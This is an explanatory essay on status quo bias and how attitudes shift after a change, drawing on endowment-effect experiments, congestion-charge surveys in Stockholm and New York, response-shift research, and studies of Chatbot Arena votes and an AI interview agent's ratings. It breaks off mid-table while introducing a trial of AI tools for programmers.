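In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, most of them in business school, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments. In the neutral version the inheritance is cash. In the other versions, much of it is already in one of the four investments, and the student can leave it there or move it at almost no cost. No student saw two versions of the same question.

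| Investment | % choosing it as the status quo | % choosing it in the neutral version | % choosing it when another was the status quo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate-risk company | 39 | 32 | 29 |
| High-risk company | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| Treasury securities | 29 | 18 | 17 |
| Municipal bonds | 47 | 32 | 21 |

Every investment did best as the status quo. The groups were small, though, and of these four differences only the one for municipal bonds is statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level. The stronger evidence comes from pooling six questions, which gave these estimates:

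share as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share as an alternative = 0.83 × neutral share

If two options are equally popular in the neutral version, each should therefore be chosen by about 58% of people when it is the status quo and about 41% when it is the alternative. Samuelson and Zeckhauser could not observe anyone reversing a choice, but if the groups were alike, the 17-point gap means that at least 17 people in 100 would have kept whichever option they started with. The other 83 may have chosen the same option either way. Being the status quo also adds most to the share of unpopular options. An option chosen by 10% of people in the neutral version rises to about 25%, while one chosen by 90% rises only to about 92%.

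Another question comes closer to making a change and then undoing it. Some students imagined running a firm in an old building and said how much extra rent they would pay to move to a newer, more convenient one. Others imagined being in the newer building and said how large a rent cut they would need to move to the old one. The new landlord would cover moving costs. On a common scale, the newer building was worth about 10% of the rent to students who imagined being in the old building and about 22% to those who imagined already being in the newer one.

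Since similar groups chose among the same options, the label probably caused these differences. But a label can also carry information. In one question, students divided water between a town and nearby farmers during a drought. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when an earlier commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. The question included figures on demand, but a student could still reasonably treat the earlier decision as a hint about what the town needed.

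The students earned nothing for their answers and, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out, had never lived with the status quo they were judging. The basic result has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans and found strong support for the bias in three, including the one about investments.

### Mugs and chocolate

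Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, used real objects and money. In one experiment, they randomly divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Buyers said at which prices they would buy one. Choosers had no mug and chose, at each price, between receiving a mug and that amount of cash.

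| Group | Median value of the mug |
| --- | --- |
| Sellers | $7.12 |
| Choosers | $3.12 |
| Buyers | $2.87 |

Sellers and choosers faced the same options, since both would go home with either a mug or some money. Sellers valued the mug more than twice as highly as choosers did, apparently because they already owned it. Economists call this the endowment effect. In other sessions, students first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for fixed sums, and they made nearly all the trades that economic theory predicts. So confusion about the rules can't easily explain why they then traded so few mugs.

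Kahneman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Knetsch that involved no prices. He gave one class mugs and later offered to swap them for Swiss chocolate, and 89% kept the mug. A second class received the chocolate first, and 10% swapped it for a mug. A third class chose between the two, and 56% picked the mug. If the classes were otherwise alike, at least 79% of students would have kept whichever object they received, which means their preferences were reference-dependent.

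Kahneman and colleagues call the effect "instant" and say that sentimental attachment cannot explain it. So if residents refuse to give up the assistant, the council cannot assume that they are all protecting something like the Sunday group, because some might have refused on the first afternoon.

### Disputes about the ownership effect

Kahneman and colleagues explain the sellers' high prices by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal (2006) argues that a simpler explanation is enough. People often have no clear preference between two things, and without one they have no motive to act. A student might have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from $3 to $7. Offered a trade at $5, she would keep the mug if she had it and keep her money if she didn't.

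Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter from either the Denver or the Philadelphia mint. Over 85% would not swap it for one from the other city, even though swapping would take almost no effort. Loss aversion does not predict this result, because nobody is likely to feel a loss when exchanging one quarter for another.

Gal considers a challenge from Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes, who asked people for price ranges instead of exact prices and found that even the top of the typical buying range was well below the bottom of the selling range. He replies that being unsure of a price is different from having no clear preference between two things. The choosers' prices are also difficult for him to explain. Choosers had no status quo to stay with, so if inertia affected buyers and sellers equally, the choosers' median should be near the midpoint of about $5. It was $3.12, close to the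 buyers' figure, which suggests that the gap came mostly from the sellers' reluctance to part with the mug.

How a council should interpret a vote depends on which of these explanations is right. A loss-averse resident expects to feel worse if the assistant goes, and that is a harm to her. If she is sticking with the assistant only out of inertia, she may not think it is better than the desk, and the council could bring the desk back without upsetting her much.

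Economists also disagree about the size of the effect. The gap between buying and selling prices did not shrink when Kahneman and colleagues repeated their markets for mugs four or five times. But Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that it disappeared for mugs when they gave participants training, paid practice and anonymity. In *Experimental Tests of The Endowment Effect*, Vernon Smith and his colleagues find that the gap can narrow while people still trade less than theory predicts. It would therefore be unwise to assume that owners always ask for twice what buyers offer and apply that ratio to a library.

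### Existence and age

People may favour an existing thing even when they neither own it nor have to choose. In *The Existence Bias* (2009), the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall reported that people judged a state of affairs more favourably when they believed it already existed. In *Longer Is Better* (2010), the same researchers varied how old people believed a thing to be. Students preferred an existing university requirement to an alternative, especially if they believed it had existed for a long time. People also thought better of acupuncture when the researchers described it as older, and rated a painting and the taste of a chocolate more highly when they believed these were older.

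These participants had nothing to lose, so loss aversion is an unlikely explanation. Acupuncture's age might be weak evidence that it works, since patients may abandon treatments that fail, although bloodletting lasted for centuries. It is harder to see why age should matter to someone who is already tasting the chocolate. Eidelman and his colleagues conclude that people use age as a rule of thumb for quality. But they measured brief impressions, and a person who rates an older painting more highly might still be happy to replace it.

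### Technologies older than the people who judge them

In *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, Smiley and Fisher (2022) applied the idea to technology in four studies, one experimental and three correlational, with 2,454 adults. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

The experiment used aerogel, a very light porous material that few people have heard of. Participants gave their age, and Smiley and Fisher randomly assigned them to read that aerogel was invented either 15 years before or 15 years after their birth. Everyone also read that it was "now widely used". They then rated its impact on society from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive), and those who believed it was older than they were gave it higher ratings.

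*Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher* (Wu, 2025) reports that the original experiment had 401 participants and an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a point on the scale. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the earlier date would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

Habit and attachment cannot explain the difference, because everyone read about the same material and few had knowingly used it. But the two dates are 30 years apart, so participants may have trusted an older material more, as Eidelman's participants did with acupuncture. They could also reasonably have thought that if a material has been in wide use since 1965, its dangers have had more time to emerge. Smiley and Fisher tested for a general preference for older things by checking whether older participants, who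 saw earlier dates, gave higher ratings. Wu analysed their data and found no sign of this, but the check is weak because older people might be warier of unfamiliar materials in general.

The effect in Wu's data may also have been larger for younger participants, at about half a point for a 20-year-old and nothing for a 60-year-old, though this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, how recent the invention seems may matter more than whether it came before the participant's birth. "Fifteen years after you were born" is only five years ago for a 20-year-old, but 45 years ago for a 60-year-old.

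Wu then repeated the experiment with 396 people from another recruitment site and did not find the effect. The average ratings were 1.15 for the earlier date and 1.04 for the later one, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.30. That interval includes both zero and the original 0.25. If the true effect were 0.25, a study of this size would fail to detect it about three times in ten. The replication has not been peer reviewed. About 70 of the participants already knew of aerogel and may have doubted the date, although leaving them out hardly changed the result. Averaging the two experiments, weighted by size, gives an effect of about 0.18, with an interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.31, so the effect may well exist but is probably small.

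The correlational studies used more than 60 real technologies, according to an interview with Fisher in Nautilus' *Why are people biased against new technology?* (2022). Participants saw each technology's date of origin and a link to its Wikipedia entry, according to the investment newsletter *Good old times, innovation edition*. They rated each technology's influence on society, and Smiley and Fisher found that a participant's age when a technology appeared strongly predicted the rating. This pattern varied with how much participants relied on the status quo when making decisions.

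It is difficult to tell what causes this pattern, because

age at invention = present age − age of the technology.

A survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of a person's age when a technology was invented from the effects of their current age and the technology's age. Older people might be more critical of technology in general. Older technologies might also get better ratings because people have already fixed or abandoned the worst ones. Fisher acknowledges that older people may simply be better placed to criticise a single technology, such as the smartphone, and he relies on the trend across many. But he describes that trend as gradual, and these other causes together could also produce a gradual trend. A sudden drop in ratings for technologies that people remember arriving would be more convincing.

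Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, offer another explanation. From two studies with 1,702 participants, they conclude that personal experience of a new technology or social change makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. People usually have more experience of the technologies they grew up with, so experience could explain much of the pattern that Smiley and Fisher attribute to the status quo. If Protzko and Schooler are right, a 70-year-old sceptic of a technology could become less sceptical by using it.

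Smiley and Fisher's result also does not explain why the same residents would oppose the assistant and then defend it a year later. Every adult in the town remembers the library before the assistant. If remembering a time without a technology makes people sceptical of it, these adults should still be sceptical, and only children born after the vote would take the assistant for granted. As those children replaced the older residents, the town's opinion could change completely over fifty years without anyone changing their mind.

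### Whether the shift is a mistake

These experiments show that a label or a few minutes of ownership can change a choice. Whether the change is a mistake depends on why it happened. For example, a student who follows the earlier water commissioner's decision may be treating it as evidence, and one who keeps her quarter gives up nothing by doing so. Kahneman and colleagues regard the gap between buying and selling prices as a real effect of ownership on what people prefer, "far from being a mistake". Fisher sees some logic in favouring things that have proved themselves over time, though he thinks people can overdo it.

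One way to test whether participants' first choices were errors would be to explain the effect to them and let them choose again. Samuelson and Zeckhauser discussed it with their students afterwards. Most accepted that the group had shown the bias but were slightly sceptical that they would fall for it themselves. A student who moved the inheritance when choosing again would be treating her first answer as an error. If she kept it where it was and could give a reason unrelated to the status quo label, we would have less reason to call her biased.

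Even that would reveal little about the library, because the experiments leave out most of what a value conservative wants to protect. Someone who has owned a mug for ten minutes has no history with it and could buy another like it at the shop. The owner's reluctance to sell therefore shows that people can favour the status quo without a conservative reason, but it does not show that residents lack such a reason after a year. The council also cannot subtract the 17 points in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's results from its own vote and treat the remainder as attachment, because the size of the effect varies so much between tasks.

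A longer experiment could separate the two better. The council could randomly assign some residents to use the assistant for a year while the others kept the desk, then offer everyone a free swap. If people who had hardly used the assistant refused to give it up as often as those who used it every week, attachment would explain very little of the refusal.

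## Studies that asked people before and after a change

People live with a road toll or a smoking ban for much longer than students keep a mug in an ownership experiment. Congestion charges are the best-studied example. Drivers pay to enter a crowded part of a city at busy times, so some change their plans and the rest get through faster. Residents tend to oppose a charge before it starts, but in several cities many have supported it once it was running.

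### Stockholm

Stockholm began charging drivers in January 2006 as a trial, although its mayor had promised voters not to. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys in which residents said how they would vote in a referendum on the charge.

| Survey | Stage | % in favour, leaving out "don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43 |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34 |
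| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53 |
| 2007 | Charge permanent | 65 |
| 2010 | Charge permanent | 67 |
| 2011 | Charge permanent | 68 |

The surveys covered slightly different areas, but people in the city were only about three points more favourable than people in the county as a whole, so the difference in area can't explain a rise of 34 points.

The obvious explanation is that the charge worked. Traffic into the centre fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30–50%. For *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010) surveyed people before and after the trial. Afterwards, people believed the charge had reduced congestion, pollution and parking problems more than they had expected, and had cost them less. Schuitema and colleagues conclude that people accepted the charge because they had experienced its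 benefits.

Eliasson doubts that this was the main reason. In his surveys, belief that the charge reduced congestion rose a little in 2006 and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Support also rose within groups that held the same belief about the charge's effects. It went from a low of 35% to a peak of 77% among those who saw "some benefits", and more than tripled among those who saw no effect.

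A rough calculation from his figures shows that a change in beliefs about congestion cannot be the whole explanation. When support was lowest, before the trial, 63% of the people who expected large benefits supported the charge. If everyone in Stockholm had come to expect large benefits and supported the charge at that rate, overall support would have been 63%. It was higher in every survey from 2007 on.

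The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Schuitema and colleagues asked about parking and personal costs as well as congestion, and a driver who found that the charge hardly disrupted her week would have learned something that Eliasson's question about congestion didn't cover. *The development of public attitudes*, a 2008 analysis of the Stockholm trial, similarly suggests that people learned less about traffic than about what the charge meant for their own well-being. That is still new information, but it can't explain the views of people who never drove into the centre, whose support followed the same pattern as everyone else's and fell furthest before the trial.

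Eliasson thinks that most people had no firm view of road pricing and judged it by their views on more familiar issues, such as taxes or the environment. Campaigners therefore fought over whether to call it an "environmental charge" or a "car toll". After 53% voted for the charge in a September 2006 referendum, its former opponents took office, brought it back and spent the revenue on a bypass. The argument moved from whether charging drivers was right to how much they should pay. Some residents may have had good reasons to change their minds. For example, anyone who had objected mainly to the mayor's broken promise had a weaker objection once voters had approved the charge.

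Hess and Borjesson (2016) attribute the rise to "status quo acceptance", a tendency to support the current situation. They base this largely on ruling out other causes, including changes in people's underlying attitudes and the gap between expected and experienced self-interest. The referendum doesn't fit this explanation very well, because the city had switched the charge off before the vote. A person who simply favoured the current situation should have voted to leave it off, unless the months of the trial had already made the charge seem normal.

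Gothenburg introduced its own congestion charge in January 2013. Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons Learned from the Implementation in Gothenburg* (2017) reports that attitudes there improved both among people who changed how they travelled and among those who just paid. The people affected were no more satisfied with their journeys than before, so better journeys are an unlikely explanation. But the improvement may not have lasted. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a review of the first ten years, reports that public support was increasing in Stockholm and declining in Gothenburg. If people simply came to like whatever was in place, support should have risen in both cities.

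### New York

New York's toll started in January 2025. In January 2019, when it was still a proposal, 52% of New York State residents supported it in a Siena poll reported in Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019). By April 2024, two months before it was due to begin, 25% supported it and 63% opposed it, amNewYork (2024) reported. Governor Kathy Hochul then paused the plan. In December 2024, when it was about to go ahead, Siena found 29% in favour and 51% against. Support fell similarly in Stockholm before the trial, when a general idea had become a charge that people expected to pay.

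Siena College's *Hochul with a Big Lead in a Very Early Democratic Primary Look* (2025) gives statewide figures from two months after the toll began. Siena College (2025) gives statewide figures for May and June.

| 2025 | % who would keep the toll | % who would end it | % giving neither answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 33 | 40 | 27 |
| May | 39 | 41 | 20 |
| June | 37 | 44 | 19 |

The difference between these figures and December's 29% doesn't necessarily mean that voters changed their minds. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) points out that the wording of the question had changed. In December, voters were asked whether they supported Hochul's decision to start the toll. In the spring, pollsters told them that Hochul wanted to keep it and President Trump wanted to end it, and asked which they preferred. Some voters may have been choosing between the politicians.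 A voter could also oppose starting the toll and still see no reason to scrap it. From March to June, both sides gained as undecided voters made up their minds, and the opponents stayed ahead.

In March, city voters preferred to keep the toll by 42% to 35%, unlike voters in the rest of the state. Suburban voters preferred to end it by 48% to 30%. Streetsblog NYC's *Election Recap* (2026) reported that Hochul won the November 2026 election for governor against Bruce Blakeman, who had promised to abolish the toll. Streetsblog, which campaigns for public transport, treats the result as a victory for the toll, but voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates.

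Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, provides better evidence by surveying the same voters in and around the city before and after the toll began. Support rose from 38% to 41%, and opposition fell by 8 points. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* estimates that the toll raised speeds inside the charging zone by 11%, with little effect on air quality. People whose commutes became shorter noticed the improvement, but Yang finds they were no more likely than others to become supporters.

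Yang also showed randomly chosen respondents simple graphics of the toll's effect on travel times, mostly on routes they didn't use. Those who saw that the toll had cut driving times were 9 points more likely to support it, and the effect was strongest among people who hadn't known this. New information can therefore change opinions of a toll, even when it concerns other people's journeys. The experiment doesn't show how much of the real change in opinion came from information, since few voters look up traffic speeds themselves.

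Respondents had also overestimated how much the toll would reduce their own driving. Before it was introduced, only 20% expected to drive once it was in place, but 33% did. People in Stockholm instead underestimated how much they had already cut back. Eliasson compares their accounts with traffic counts and estimates that they failed to notice about three-quarters of the reduction in their own car trips.

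### The first days after a change

Over several months, people have time to learn, adapt and form attachments, so it is difficult to tell which of these changed their attitudes. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies in which the psychologist Kristin Laurin avoided much of this problem by comparing attitudes in the days just before a change took effect with attitudes in the days just after.

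One study looked at a San Francisco ban on selling plastic water bottles, another at an Ontario ban on smoking in certain public places, and a third at American attitudes to Donald Trump around his inauguration in January 2017. In each case, people viewed the change more favourably, or played down its drawbacks for them, once it had happened. After the Ontario ban took effect, smokers there recalled having done a smaller share of their past smoking in the places it covered.

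New information is an unlikely cause because almost nothing had happened that people could learn from. The day before the San Francisco ban, a resident knew that it was coming and what it covered. A day or two later, the main difference was that the ban was in force. She had barely experienced its effects and hadn't formed new habits.

The change in the smokers' memories suggests rationalisation. Someone who merely preferred the status quo might come to like the ban, but she would have no reason to revise her memory of how much she used to smoke on restaurant patios. If she remembers smoking there only rarely, though, she can believe that she has lost little by the ban. The library resident rationalises in the same way when he decides that the desk was never much use.

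Even when people are asked just a few days apart, things other than the change itself can affect their answers. An inauguration comes with a speech and a lot of news, and a law that comes into force may make people reluctant to tell a researcher that they dislike it. A comparison over a few days also can't show whether the boost lasts.

Believing that a change is inevitable could also affect people's opinion of it beforehand. Eliasson cites work by Jens Schade and Markus Baum, who found that people viewed road pricing more favourably if they thought it was bound to happen. To measure this effect, the town council could survey residents the day before the assistant went live and again two days later. Any rise in approval between the two surveys would not be due to the Sunday group.

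### When the rating standard moves

People may also give a different rating because they use the scale differently. Health researchers encountered this problem when patients with serious illnesses rated their quality of life about as highly as they had before, or as highly as healthy people did. In *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999) distinguish three ways the meaning of a patient's answer can change.

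Suppose a woman rates her health 7 out of 10 before a stroke and 7 again a year after it. She may have changed what she counts as a 7, because she used to compare herself with her running club and now compares herself with other patients. This is called recalibration. Her priorities may have changed, so that seeing friends matters more and walking fast matters less. Or her concept of health may have changed from having nothing wrong with her to being able to run her own life.

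Something similar may have happened in Stockholm, where Eliasson suggests that people came to expect a bigger benefit before calling it "large". If so, some people who said "large" in 2006 could have said "some" in 2011 about the same traffic. The dispute over whether the charge was a tax or an environmental measure looks more like a change of concept.

Researchers try to detect recalibration with the then-test. After the change, they ask people to rate their present state and also to rate their earlier state again, using their present standard. In the library, a resident might give these ratings for how well the library answers her questions:

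| Rating | When she gives it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desk, first rating (*pre*) | Before the change | 7 |
| Assistant (*post*) | A year later | 7 |
| Desk, rated again (*then*) | A year later | 9 |

The ordinary comparison, 7 against 7, suggests that nothing has changed. The then-test divides it into two parts:

*post* − *pre* = (*post* − *then*) + (*then* − *pre*)

0 = (7 − 9) + (9 − 7) = −2 + 2.

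The service has become 2 points worse by her present standard, but her ratings don't show the decline because she now marks 2 points more generously.

This assumes she remembers the desk accurately. If nostalgia makes her remember it as one point better than it was, then by her present standard she would rate the actual desk 8. In that case, the service has become only 1 point worse, and her standard has moved by only 1 point. We can't determine from the three scores which of these is true.

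Geoffrey Norman (2003), in *Hi! How are you?*, argues that people often infer their earlier state instead of remembering it. They start from how they are now and work backwards, using a theory of how they must have changed. A patient who thinks operations help people may conclude that she was in a terrible state before hers.

The Stockholm surveys show how unreliable memory can be. In 2006, 29% of respondents said that they had become more positive about the charge that year. When researchers asked about 2006 again in 2007, only 13% said so. Yet the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points between the 2005 and 2006 surveys, so many people had apparently forgotten that they once thought otherwise. Asking them to rate their old opinion again would have been of little use.

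The then-test also does not detect changed priorities or concepts. The stroke patient may remember her earlier life perfectly and still rate it by what matters to her now.

### When experience makes the verdict worse

Support doesn't always grow with experience. In the University of Aberdeen's *Congestion charging more likely to be accepted if public experience trial period*, Schuitema warned that a trial without visible benefits would probably make people less willing to accept a charge. People may also think less of a technology they already use after spending some time without it.

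In the weeks before the American elections of November 2018, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and colleagues asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). The researchers randomly chose some of those who would accept $102 or less and paid them $102 to deactivate. By the end, the users who deactivated knew less about the news, but they had spent more time with friends and family and reported slightly better well-being. They also asked for less money to stay off Facebook for another four weeks than people who had kept using it, and many continued to use it less after the payments stopped.

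The fall in price was modest, and Facebook remained worth a good deal to most participants. The result is still important because Allcott and colleagues gave people recent experience of being without Facebook, while most before-and-after studies give people recent experience only of the new state. After a year, for example, library residents know the assistant but have not used the desk recently.

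Their participants may have learned that a month without Facebook was better than they had feared. They may also have lost the habit, so that their preferences changed, or started to treat life without Facebook as the status quo. Any of these would lower the price. The random assignment establishes that leaving caused the fall but can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't settle whether the earlier or the later price better measures what Facebook is worth.

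### Giving something up alone or together

In that study, each person left while most of her friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. They also asked how the students valued an arrangement in which they and the other students all left.

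The average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok alone and $47 to leave Instagram alone. But the average user would have *paid* $28 for everyone to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. If we set the value of the present situation at zero, an average TikTok user's answers look like this:

| Situation | Value to her |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone leaves TikTok, including her | $28 |
| Everyone stays | $0 |
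| She leaves and the others stay | −$59 |

The $87 difference between the first row and the last is roughly the value she places on not being left out while others keep using TikTok. The figure is rough because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the study used a different measure for each situation. Her answers are still consistent, because the questions involve different comparisons. "Would you give it up alone?" is about leaving while everyone else still has TikTok, whereas "Would you rather it did not exist?" compares the present with a world in which nobody has it. A company could truthfully report that its users would have to be paid to leave, even if most of them wished its product had never launched.

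These students had not experienced a world without TikTok, so their judgments of it are forecasts, and some might miss the app more than they expect. Losing touch with other students for a month is also different from TikTok disappearing. But a wider baseline was enough to reverse the verdict, even if no one's tastes had changed.

Using a library assistant is less social than using TikTok, so a resident who stops loses little from her neighbours' continued use. But their use does harm her if it led the council to close the library desk. With no one left to ask, she may refuse to give up the assistant and still wish the council had never installed it. A survey that asks only whether she would stop using it will count her as satisfied.

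### What each design can separate

The six sources of divergence described for the library can all affect the same survey result. Study designs differ in which of these sources they can rule out.

| Design | Example | What it helps to separate | What it leaves mixed together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated cross-sections: new samples answer the same questions | Eliasson | New information from other causes, if researchers also ask about beliefs | Changed preferences, moved standards, rationalisation and changes in who lives there |
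| Panel: the same people answer each time | Yang | Changes of mind from changes in population; each person's beliefs and experience from her verdict | Changed preferences, moved standards and rationalisation |
| Short-interval comparison | Laurin | Rationalisation or a liking for the status quo from learning and new bearers of value | Rationalisation, a new baseline and the news of the day |
| Paid deactivation | Allcott and colleagues | The effect of going without from other events at the time | New information, lost habits and a new starting point |

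The questions matter as well as the design. Repeated surveys can reveal a different baseline only if researchers name the alternative, as Bursztyn and colleagues did. Siena asked voters whether to keep or end the toll, but their answers don't show whether they were comparing the tolled streets with the streets of 2024 or with the streets they would have had in 2025 without the toll.

A panel is usually better than a series of new samples, because opponents of a toll might move away, and the remaining residents would then look as if they had changed their minds. But following the same voters doesn't remove the effect of events between surveys on their opinions. *The Political Economy of Congestion Pricing*, the public registration of Yang's study, puts the first survey in May 2024. Between then and the last survey, Hochul paused the toll and revived it at a lower price, and the country elected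 a president who had promised to end it.

Paying people to deactivate Facebook controls for outside events much better, since those who left and those who stayed lived through the same election. But the sample is narrower, because Allcott and colleagues could measure the effect of leaving only among users willing to deactivate for $102 or less, and the people most attached to Facebook had asked for more.

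None of the four designs can identify new things of value by itself. If support for the assistant appeared only after several months, the reason might be the Sunday group or habit. To find out which, the council would have to ask residents what they would lose if the assistant were removed, then check whether those who name the group attend it.

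## Evidence from AI systems in use

People who judge an AI product in different years may be judging different systems, because companies often update the underlying model without changing the product's name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the model behind ChatGPT handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March. So when users complain that an assistant has got worse, they may be right, or they may have started to expect more. To tell which, we need people's opinions, at different times, of a system that has stayed the same.

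### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such opinions on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors have little chance to favor a model out of loyalty or mark it down because of its reputation.

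Chen and colleagues kept only votes on pairs of models with fixed versions. Each model was either a dated release, such as gpt-4-0613, or one whose maker had published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

If Arena had simply shown weaker models more often in 2024, "both are bad" votes would have risen across the site without anyone becoming harder to please. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each pair only with itself. In their basic model, the chance that a vote on pair *p* is "both are bad" is

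αₚ + β × months since May 2023,

where αₚ is the pair's own usual level and β is the monthly change.

They estimate β at 1.71 percentage points a month, which is large given that "both are bad" votes make up only 17.1% of the total. Most pairs were on the site for just a few months, and 92% of the votes date from 2024, so the trend comes from many short, overlapping comparisons. But people judged fourteen pairs often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

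Chen and colleagues explain a vote with a threshold, *r*, which is the quality an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. If the two answers seem to her to have qualities *a* and *b*, she votes "both are bad" when

max(*a*, *b*) < *r*.

Suppose a voter rates two models' answers 5 and 6 out of 10. If her threshold for an acceptable answer is 5.5, she votes for the second. If it rises to 6.5, she rejects both, though she still thinks the second is better. People can therefore reject more answers without changing their minds about which model is stronger.

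That fits the votes from 2024. Rejections rose by 1.91 points a month, but when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often in August as in January. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share of these votes fell by as much as nine points. Few people were voting then, and they were voting on a small set of early models.

Chen and colleagues checked whether rejections rose because people were asking harder questions, companies were running the same models with different settings, or the website had changed. Rejections still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy requests in English, by 1.41 for pairs of dated versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and by at least 1.03 in periods between changes to the voting page. The public log doesn't include the text of the requests, so they had to rely on labels such as language and difficulty.

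Among 24,508 voters who took part over at least a month, each voter's own rejections rose by an average of 1.90 points a month, so the arrival of fussier people does not seem to explain the whole increase. When Chen and colleagues compared votes by the same person on the same pair, more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. Newcomers were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers on their first recorded vote for each month later they arrived. Because the log identifies voters by network address, an office or a family could count as one voter, but that is unlikely to produce a steady rise.

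Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trend was common to all the models. For each of eighteen models with many votes, they estimated the monthly change in rejections on pairs that did not include that model. If rejections on those pairs rose by 8 points between January and May, they subtracted 8 points from the model's own rise over the same months. This reduced the average trend from +1.40 points a month to +0.19. A company that tracked only its own model could therefore have concluded that the model was getting worse when voters were judging every model more harshly. But the subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all the models, including any change in people's requests that the labels missed, so the evidence that the voters themselves changed comes mainly from following the same people.

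The votes also don't show whether voters raised their threshold or examined answers more closely. Suppose an answer cites a book that does not exist. A voter who missed this in 2023 might notice it in 2024 and reject the answer. Another voter might see nothing wrong with the answer in either year but reject it in 2024 because she expects more of AI. Only the second voter has had a response shift, like the patient who changed what she counted as a 7. A company should fix the false citation, but it might reasonably discount the second voter's complaint when judging whether its model had declined.

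Chen and colleagues suspect that better models raised people's standards. They cannot confirm this, because the models on Arena improved at an almost constant rate, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months. The voters were also people who enjoy comparing AI models, and the votes end in August 2024.

Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start of those fifteen months and 20.6% at the end, so the rejection rate alone would not have shown the progress.

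### A stricter reviewer joins

A score can also stay flat because different people are giving it. In the preliminary working paper *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews and scored nine aspects of them, such as audio quality and the pace of Zara's speech.

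One reviewer scored recordings from every batch. Another joined on 21 May, and his scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than hers on the same batches. By 10 August he was scoring 112 of the 260 recordings in a batch, or 43%, so his strictness lowered the average by

0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations.

Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who did the scoring, it rose by 0.48. Over the whole period, the raw scores showed almost no trend, at 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted scores rose by 0.102 a month. The original reviewer's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month, so the improvement does not depend on the adjustment.

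A single correction for strictness would not have made the two reviewers' ratings comparable. The new reviewer judged delays in Zara's replies much more harshly than his colleague did, but nearly agreed with her about the structure of the conversation. He reported critical failures in 2.0% of recordings, compared with 5.0% for her.

Zhang and Esposito assume that each reviewer's own standard stayed roughly the same. Zara improved by more than the adjusted scores suggest if both reviewers were becoming pickier, as Arena's voters did, and by less if they were getting used to its faults. Complaints from applicants are some independent evidence that Zara improved, since support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. But the mix of applicants changed over the summer, so the tickets are better evidence of the direction of the change than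 of its size.

### When people won't work without AI

Reviewers with different standards can at least watch the same recording. Comparing work done with AI to work done without it is harder, especially once people rely on AI.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The participants were 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, which publish their code for others to use and improve. They listed 246 real tasks from these projects, and for almost every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading tools in early 2025.

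The programmers forecast the effect of AI before the tasks and estimated it again after the study. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the results work out as follows:

| | Effect of AI on time | Time with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
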